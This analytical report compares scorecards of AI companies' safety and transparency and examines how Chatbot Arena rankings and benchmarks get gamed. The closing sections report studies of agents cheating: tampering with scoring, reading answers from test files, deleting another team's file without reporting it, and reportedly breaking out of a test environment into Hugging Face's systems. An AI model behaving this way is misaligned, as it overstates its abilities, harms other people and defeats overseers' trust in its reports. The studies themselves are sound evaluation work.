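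The staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets, with a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. Chinese companies publish few voluntary safety pledges, partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. Without the summaries, a reviewer used to American practice might mistake this for indifference.

Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode. According to the two-page summary by the Future of Life Institute, they volunteered. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise, on a scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

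The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Because the domains count equally, an indicator in a domain with four indicators has on average two and a half times the weight of one in Information Sharing, which has ten. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. For example, an average of 2.0 could come from three Cs, or from an A, a C and an F.

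Companies can influence the evidence through the survey, and the institute invites corrections by email. But unlike the Forrester Wave process, the institute's published method has no stage at which companies review their draft grades.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Grade | Score | Grade in Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
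| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated |

The highest grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing. Existential Safety was the weakest domain, where the top grade was a D+, given to Anthropic and OpenAI. In Risk Assessment, reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

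Some of the letter grades depend on small differences. The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ at one point, but its table gives a C, which fits the scale because a C+ starts at 2.3. If four reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer raising one of OpenAI's grades from C to C+ would add about 0.01 to its overall score. Two such changes would have been enough for a C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The scores are more useful than the labels, as with vendors near a dividing line on a Magic Quadrant.

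### Changes in companies and changes in method

The first edition appeared in late 2024 and covered six companies. The Winter 2025 edition covered eight, and Mistral was added in 2026. A company's rank can therefore change because the set of rated companies has changed, so comparisons over the whole period are rough.

The last two editions are easier to compare because 35 of the 37 indicators are the same. The two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, belong to Current Harms. The panel also gained one member, Robert Trager of Oxford.

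Meta's rise from D to D+ probably reflects a change in the company, at least in part. It had published a safety framework with more detail on how harm might occur, and it had run more tests internally and with outsiders. Its new score would have moved it from sixth place to fourth even if Z.ai and xAI had not fallen from their D grades.

The reasons for xAI's fall from D to F are harder to separate. Reviewers failed it in Current Harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. That grade reflects conduct, but the new incidents indicator also made such conduct more likely to count. xAI also answered the previous survey but not this one, so reviewers had less evidence that might have helped it.

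OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may mean very little, because its score is close to the boundary between the two grades. Z.ai and DeepSeek also fell, but the institute doesn't identify anything specific that got worse at either company. Reviewers may have become stricter as models became more capable. The institute could check this by mixing a few undated 2025 grading sheets in with the new ones and seeing whether reviewers give them the same grades as before.

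### Three other scorecards

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates only the safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion gets 0% if the framework does not mention it and 100% if the text meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

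The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would get only 54%, so the percentages are better for comparing companies than for judging whether any is safe enough. SaferAI publishes its quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for all 780 scores, which makes its judgements much easier to check than the confidential grades behind the AI Safety Index. SaferAI ranked the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, third, and discloses a conflict of interest because it had helped G42 write it.

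*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), led from Stanford University, scores 13 companies on how much they disclose. Two researchers independently judged whether each company had disclosed enough on each of 100 indicators, from the sources of its training data to its protection for whistleblowers. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

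Companies have far more opportunity to influence this score. They can write their own transparency reports. Every company also receives its initial scores and can contest them or disclose more, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points in 2025 and raised AI21 Labs' score by 19. The researchers list their own ties to industry. One co-founded Together AI, and another joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores but before publication.

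The fourth scorecard, AI Lab Watch, is a project by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, on how companies work to avert catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, its last update was on September 15, 2025.

| Scorecard | What it rates | What companies may see or correct | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Policies, tests, incidents, governance and disclosure | A survey, and corrections by email | July 2026 |
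| SaferAI's ratings | The text of safety frameworks | Full reasons for every published score | July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Public disclosure | Initial scores, which they can contest | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Work to avert catastrophic risks | Published scores | September 2025 |

The number of AI company scorecards is still growing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a separate assessment of leading developers' risk management, which UC Berkeley published in April 2026.

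### Where the raters agree

Eight of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index also appear in the transparency index, and five have a SaferAI score.

| Company | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) | SaferAI | Transparency index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
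| Alibaba | 0.87 | Not rated | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not rated | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not rated | 18 |

Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in some places, but only the figures in the table are consistent with the average they report.

All three raters put Anthropic first among these companies. The rank correlation between the AI Safety Index and the transparency index is 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. SaferAI rates five of these companies and puts them in the same order as the AI Safety Index, except that it scores Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind.

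This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters share material. The Future of Life Institute bases its Safety Frameworks domain on SaferAI's categories and draws on SaferAI's evidence. Its Existential Safety domain also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's framework, the institute's reviewers might miss it too. The transparency index is a more independent check, but it measures something different.

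The disagreements help show what each rating measures. DeepSeek ranks fourth of the eight companies on transparency but seventh on safety. It had released its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and described its architecture and computing hardware, so outsiders could learn a good deal about how DeepSeek built the model. But it had not published a safety framework, so they could learn very little about how it would handle a dangerous model.

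The ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta are more puzzling. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while other raters also count safety research and documents about individual models. But reviewers for the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind slightly ahead even in the Safety Frameworks domain, with a C against Meta's C-, so the broader evidence cannot fully explain the disagreement. The reviewers may have read newer versions of the frameworks or cared less about firm wording.

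### Disclosures that followed a rating

The clearest evidence that companies respond comes from the transparency index. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on public information. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Because the companies wrote these reports for the index, the rating was the immediate cause of the new disclosures.

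At the end of 2024, only 5 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft had published anything about how they did so. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed such measures. Wan and colleagues credit their index with some of the increase, though the two groups of companies are not the same.

Some companies later disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither gave the same information for its 2025 model. The average score fell back to 41, but much of that fall could be due to changes in the method. The researchers had replaced or changed 91 of the 100 indicators, often to make them stricter, and had added companies that disclosed little. But seven of the nine companies rated in both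 years also scored lower, including Meta (60 to 31) and Mistral (55 to 18). A high score was still possible under the new indicators, since IBM rose from 64 to 95.

Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

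A company that doesn't submit a report is likely to get a lower score. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers had to compile. Some of that gap comes from private information that only the company could provide. But the companies that wrote their own reports also averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the others, on six indicators that any outsider could check, such as whether the model's weights were public. They were probably somewhat more open to begin with.

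The AI Safety Index has had steadier participation. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight companies took part in the survey for the Winter 2025 edition. Five of nine did so in 2026, and since xAI had dropped out, at least one other company must have joined. The institute publishes the answers in full, so companies that complete the survey are also making a public disclosure. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*), but he is promoting his own project, and no company confirmed his claim in the article.

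Companies that disclose more can also give reviewers more to criticise. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then told OpenAI to assess such risks earlier. OpenAI still shared the top grade for Risk Assessment, which suggests that reviewers did not penalise it much for being open.

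### Commitments weakened despite a rating

SaferAI published its previous ratings in July 2025 (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). The following month, xAI replaced its draft safety framework with a weaker one. xAI had promised in the draft that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in the final version it says only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. It also dropped the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

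Google DeepMind revised its framework while Stelling and colleagues were scoring it. The old version set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers to acceleration "from historical rates" and gives no number. It also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Both companies lost points for these changes, but neither reversed them during the study.

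In the most important retreat, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic changed its commitment in February 2026 and explained its reasons at length. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-.

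These cases show that a poor or falling score is not enough to hold a company to a promise when competition pushes the other way. Ratings may still have had some effect, because the companies might have weakened their commitments further without them. A company can also weaken its written commitments while strengthening its internal practices, which outsiders would not see.

Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one, which would explain both the responses and the retreats. Five of the companies they rated belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the range. If this explanation is right, a rating may move a company out of the bottom group and then stop having much effect. The explanation doesn't fit xAI, which came last or near last in both indexes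 and took part in neither.

### What would show that a rating was the cause

A policy that appears after a rating may have other causes. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after governments secured promises to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. California now requires large developers to publish them, and the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to supply them to regulators. Google DeepMind's latest framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk named in the European code. These promises and rules explain the new frameworks better than any scorecard does.

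The same problem will affect the next transparency index. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Stanford group has aligned its indicators with the official template. Scores for training data should therefore rise even if every company ignores the index.

A rater could separate these influences when it changes its indicators. Suppose it has 20 possible topics for disclosure, and 20% of companies currently disclose each one. It picks ten at random for its scorecard. A year later, 45% of companies disclose the topics on the scorecard and 30% disclose the others. Law, customers and fashion would explain the ten-point rise that both groups share. The extra 15 points would be good evidence of the scorecard's effect, although companies might have moved effort from the omitted topics to the rated ones.

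The Stanford group introduced 55 new indicators in 2025, which would allow a rougher version of this test. But the group picked topics that had become important rather than choosing at random, and companies might have disclosed more about those topics anyway. Internal documents showing that a company changed a policy to improve its grade would be more direct evidence, as Gartner's emails were in the NetScout case.

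### Do scorecards reward documents over conduct?

SaferAI's ratings are the most exposed to this objection because they cover only what a framework says. xAI had committed to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits. SaferAI reported this lapse but still gave xAI 75% on the criterion for publicly disclosing risks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that make detailed promises and break them, and underrate careful companies that write little down. They also note that companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Such companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to keep them.

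A company can earn a point on the transparency index by stating that it lacks a figure, such as the energy used in training, and naming the supplier that has it. This rule is sensible because a company that rents computers may not know how much power they use. But it means a high score reflects how well a company has explained itself much more than whether its practices are good.

The AI Safety Index also grades conduct. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, for example, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Recalculating the scores without Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing, the domains that depend most heavily on published text, gives a rough test of how much the documents matter. Anthropic would score about 2.4, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 1.8 and Meta 1.1. All four scores fall, but the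 order stays the same.

In Current Harms, the domain closest to observed outcomes, Meta gets a D-, below Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which both get a C- although neither has published a safety framework. Meta's fourth place overall therefore depends heavily on its policies and testing. That may be reasonable in a rating meant to anticipate disasters, but the Current Harms grade is more useful to a reader who wants to know which products have caused the least harm.

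Regulators can also enforce a specific written commitment, which they can't do with a test result. California, for example, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. The objection is strongest for vague promises, which SaferAI already marks down. However, neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute has inside access to the companies, and the institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some proposals would address this by giving auditors inside access.

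### Can a campaigner be a fair rater?

A rater can have an interest in the result even if no company pays it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and poor grades support its case. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. Axios points out that several reviewers, including Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

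The interest also appears in the indicators. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can get credit for supporting its rater's campaign and cooperating with the rating, a problem Gartner's critics would recognise.

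The effect on the grades is probably small. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in Information Sharing equally, these two together would make up about 3% of the overall grade. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, according to Cumming, and the company answered the survey, but it got only a D in that domain.

The institute's views make the industry look somewhat worse, but they do little to explain which companies come first and last. Existential Safety counts for a sixth of the total grade, and someone who thinks AI is unlikely to escape human control could reasonably ignore it. Leaving it out would raise Anthropic to about 2.9 (a B-) and OpenAI to about 2.4 (a C+), while DeepSeek and Mistral would still fail.

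Other raters rank the companies in a similar order, which makes favouritism towards a particular company less likely. This agreement cannot rule out that the grades are too harsh, because the ranking would stay the same if reviewers took half a point off every company. Critics can use the institute's published evidence to challenge individual facts, but without each reviewer's grades they cannot see whether the panel's best-known campaigners graded more severely than the others.

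Mistral had a different complaint, telling Axios that the Index penalises companies with open-weight models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. It has a point about at least one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can hardly do that once it has released the weights. But it can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had no framework. Developers of open-weight models also scored higher on average in the transparency index, so not all raters penalise openness.

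### Grades in advertising and ratings by analyst firms

IBM promotes its transparency score in several publications. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises the 95% result and a lead of 23 percentage points over the next model. An IBM announcement about a management certificate cites a top-five rank in the same index. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* mentions the "number one spot" while promoting new disclosures for Granite 4.0, although the Stanford group had scored Granite 3.3.

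The score is genuine, but an index of disclosure isn't enough to show that a company is a "leader in responsible AI". IBM had good reason to pursue a high score, because its customers are businesses, which may ask where a model's training data came from before they build a product on it. The three highest scores in the index all went to companies that sell mainly to businesses. Almost every answer in IBM's report follows the format of the examples that the researchers had supplied. This was sensible preparation, and it produced real disclosures, including an estimate that one model cost $10 million to build. Smaller developers that want a high score can now use IBM's report as a template.

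Absolute grades limit selective advertising, which a "Leaders" quadrant does not. Anthropic could truthfully say that it came first in the AI Safety Index, but a customer who looked up the result would find a C+ and a list of broken or weakened promises.

The analyst firms have entered the AI market by rating vendors of AI tools. Gartner's chart of AI governance platforms and its planned chart of tools for evaluating AI agents cover software that helps organisations manage or test AI. Neither chart assesses whether the developer of the underlying model handles dangerous capabilities responsibly. If Gartner applied its usual fifteen criteria to the developers themselves, safety would count for only part of the score, alongside sales, marketing and geographic reach.

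## What tests of AI models show about gaming

Some critics complain that scorecards reward documents. Tests of AI models avoid this problem because the rater runs the model and scores what it does. These tests are also harder for developers to refuse than security software tests are for vendors. Microsoft could leave MITRE's evaluations by not sending its product, but once an AI model is on sale, a rater can usually test it as an ordinary customer. However, developers have found other ways to influence their results, and some models now cheat on tests without help from their developers.

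### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The ranking measures what users like, not safety. Each of these contests is a "battle", and the Arena turns the results into scores with a standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

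Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, it should win 64% of their battles. With a 10-point lead, it should win 51.4%. Few users would notice an advantage that small, but it can move a model up several places in the ranking.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected a sample of battles from early 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing under anonymous labels. They found 27 from Meta (all in the run-up to Llama 4's release), 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for images.

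Developers have a legitimate reason to test models privately, because they want to know how people react to a model before they release it. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the Arena under the codename "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But a developer could test many versions and let the public see only the best score.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had submitted its own models to the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few battles. LMArena, which runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, counting image models, more than OpenAI or xAI had. Singh and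 colleagues count four such models on the main ranking and say they entered those only for their experiments.

### Why the best of many equal entries scores too high

Suppose a developer enters ten copies of the same model, whose true score is 1200. Because each copy meets different users and opponents, they score 1186, 1191, 1195, 1197, 1199, 1201, 1203, 1206, 1209 and 1213. The average is 1200, but the developer publishes only the highest score, 1213. Bond issuers gain the same way when they shop for ratings, except that here one rater supplies all the ratings.

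The gain from luck alone depends on the number of entries and votes, and can be estimated roughly. If a model faces evenly matched opponents, the random error in its score has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. The highest score among ten equally good entries will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, among 27 about 2.0 and among 50 about 2.2.

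| Equal entries | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the difference was ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains four places.

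The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Some of this gap may be real, because the two versions had different strengths.

### The dispute over the size of the gain

The researchers' simulation suggested much larger gains than those in the table. In one passage they report an increase of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table.

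Much of the disagreement is about what to count as error. The simulated versions differed in true ability, so picking the best one selected for both skill and luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, argues that only the gain from luck is an error, and that it fades as new users vote. The operators consider helping a developer find its best version part of a benchmark's purpose.

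The operators have the stronger argument about luck. If the lucky copy in the example got 1,000 votes before release, its expected lead would fall from 13 points to 6.5 after 1,000 new votes, and to about 1 point after 9,000, even if the old votes still counted. But a gain from skill is harmless only if the version that Arena users prefer is also better for everyone else.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in April 2025, but the released model puzzled users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Qihoo had caused a similar mismatch ten years earlier by giving testing laboratories special versions of its antivirus software. After the Maverick episode,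 the leaderboard's operators promised new rules to prevent further confusion, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

Developers can also train on the kind of question that Arena users ask. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt users send to that model, and testing more versions brings in more prompts. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received less than a third.

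To measure how much Arena data help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different data mixtures. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the gain on the Arena itself could be quite different. Singh and colleagues had already noted that rankings on the two correlate at 98.6%. But a high correlation among models trained in ordinary ways doesn't guarantee that a model trained for one test will do equally well on the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Arena data help on Arena-like questions than of how far they would raise a model's Arena ranking.

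### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. The operators did neither. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version.

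Arena's rules do deal with luck. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In its first reply to the study, LMArena had proposed this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena also says it cannot pause or stop a public model's test once the test has begun, so a developer can no longer drop out after a poor start.

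To address the Maverick problem, Arena also requires a developer that wants a score before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena also lists the models it has retired from battles, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had largely stopped appearing in battles while the official list of retired models had only 47.

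A developer can still choose, out of 27 versions, the one that Arena's users like best. This does little harm to readers who want to know which model people enjoy talking to, but it may mislead those who treat the ranking as a measure of general quality, and they cannot see how many versions the developer tried.

### Raters that sell to the developers they rank

The Arena has become a business since the study. It became a company in April 2025, and that September it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed results from its users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that sales reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the Arena's customers.

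Leong defended Gartner on the grounds that most of its income comes from buyers. That defence would not work for Arena, because the public reads its ranking for free and developers are among its main sources of income. But Arena calculates its scores from users' votes with published software and releases some of the votes, so an employee would have much less room to favour a customer than an analyst scoring "innovation" has. No evidence has emerged that a customer paid for a higher score. The rules on private testing and on how often each model appears leave more room for judgement, and large developers benefit from those rules.

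Companies that sell training data have a more direct conflict of interest. Scale AI supplies developers with examples written by experts, and it also runs a ranking called SEAL, for which experts judge models on questions kept secret so that developers can't train on them. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) raises the concern that Scale's customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it ranks. Such a company could choose questions that suit its customers. Even if it doesn't, judges who also wrote training examples may prefer models that have learned to answer as they do.

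Bansal and Maini tested the second possibility with AI models in place of human experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed about equally on the Arena at the time, each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (Model A) and another on Claude's (Model B). Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude judged their answers.

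| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (51%) | 396 (49%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39%) | 489 (61%) |

Each judge rated the model trained on its own answers more favorably than the other judge did. On the Arena's scale, Model A led by 7 points when GPT-4o was the judge and trailed by 81 points when Claude was, so the choice of judge determined which model came first.

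With only two judges, the experiment can't show how much of the bias came from each. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4o was almost unbiased and Claude was strongly biased. If Model B deserved to win 55% of the time, each judge favoured the model it had helped train by about six percentage points. The judges were also AI models, whose judgments may be more uniform than those of a large group of human experts, and Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in SEAL's actual rankings. The experiment shows that a rater can favour its customers without anyone intending it, but not that any rater has done so.

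They suggest that raters publish a statement of their financial interests. The non-profit evaluator Transluce already does something similar. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue was donated from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, and that Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. These are large shares, but readers can at least take them into account when Transluce evaluates a Claude model.

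### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI had a similar interest, because OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark, but it did not tell readers until after it had published the benchmark. Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that were then extremely hard for AI models, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the funding at about the same time.

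In January 2025 a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Its promise not to train on them was only verbal.

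Epoch then described the arrangement publicly. It set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to compare a model's results on those with its results on the rest. A model that had learned the solutions OpenAI had should do much worse on the 50. Epoch also tested the models itself, and in April 2025 it found that the released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems.

The gap between 25% and 10% does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had let its model use more computing power, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released o3 was a different version from the one in December. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI trained on the solutions. But until Epoch ran its own test, readers had to rely on OpenAI for o3's score, and OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, held most of the answers and graded its own model.

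### Gray Swan's test of cheating

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat at ordinary work, which is known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

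Gray Swan publishes the average rate over the 25 scenarios for 20 models. Further rates come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
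| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and a single grade for the company would hide that difference. The order near the top is less certain, because a difference of 0.3 percentage points amounts to very few runs.

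The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios, which Gray Swan's researchers write themselves. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 gets 4%, as does a model that cheats once in every 25 runs whatever the scenario. If Gray Swan had replaced that one scenario, the first model might have scored zero, while the second would still have scored about 4%. A separate rate for each scenario would let readers tell the two models apart.

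Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot include them in training data. This makes the test hard to prepare for, but outsiders cannot judge whether a scenario was fair, which they can do with MITRE's published results. The secrecy is also incomplete, because when a rater tests a model that runs on the developer's servers, the scenarios pass through those servers. The main protection is then the developer's promises about customer data.

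The company also sells security products and testing for AI models, and it has worked with developers that it ranks. For example, Gray Swan developed and ran a test of resistance to malicious instructions, and Anthropic published results from it when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The tracker's list of changes for December 2, 2026 includes results for a version of an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is Gray Swan's name for models that it has made more secure. The same entry mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating test. If Meta helped to write or pay for the test, readers need to know which, because Meta competes with the developers in the table.

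These ties put Gray Swan in much the same position as Gartner, though Gray Swan counts recorded actions instead of scoring opinions. The ties are not evidence that Gray Swan adjusted a result. A second laboratory could check whether the ranking holds by running its own scenarios.

### When the model games the test

Gray Swan set out to measure cheating, but cheating also distorts tests of other things. To game the security tests, a vendor's engineers had to tune the product, whereas an AI agent can look for a shortcut to a high score during the test, even if its developer would prefer that it didn't. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

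*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much this can inflate a score. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. Excluding passes that involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files, the average was 26.1%. Some models' scores were up to five times too high.

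The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more often after a warning. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, which may be harder to notice.

Other counts are much lower. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit in which NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a well-known set of hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found attempted cheating in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The studies used different models, tasks and search methods, and some counted attempts while others counted successes. NIST warned that its review could have missed cases,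 and AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have overlooked some.

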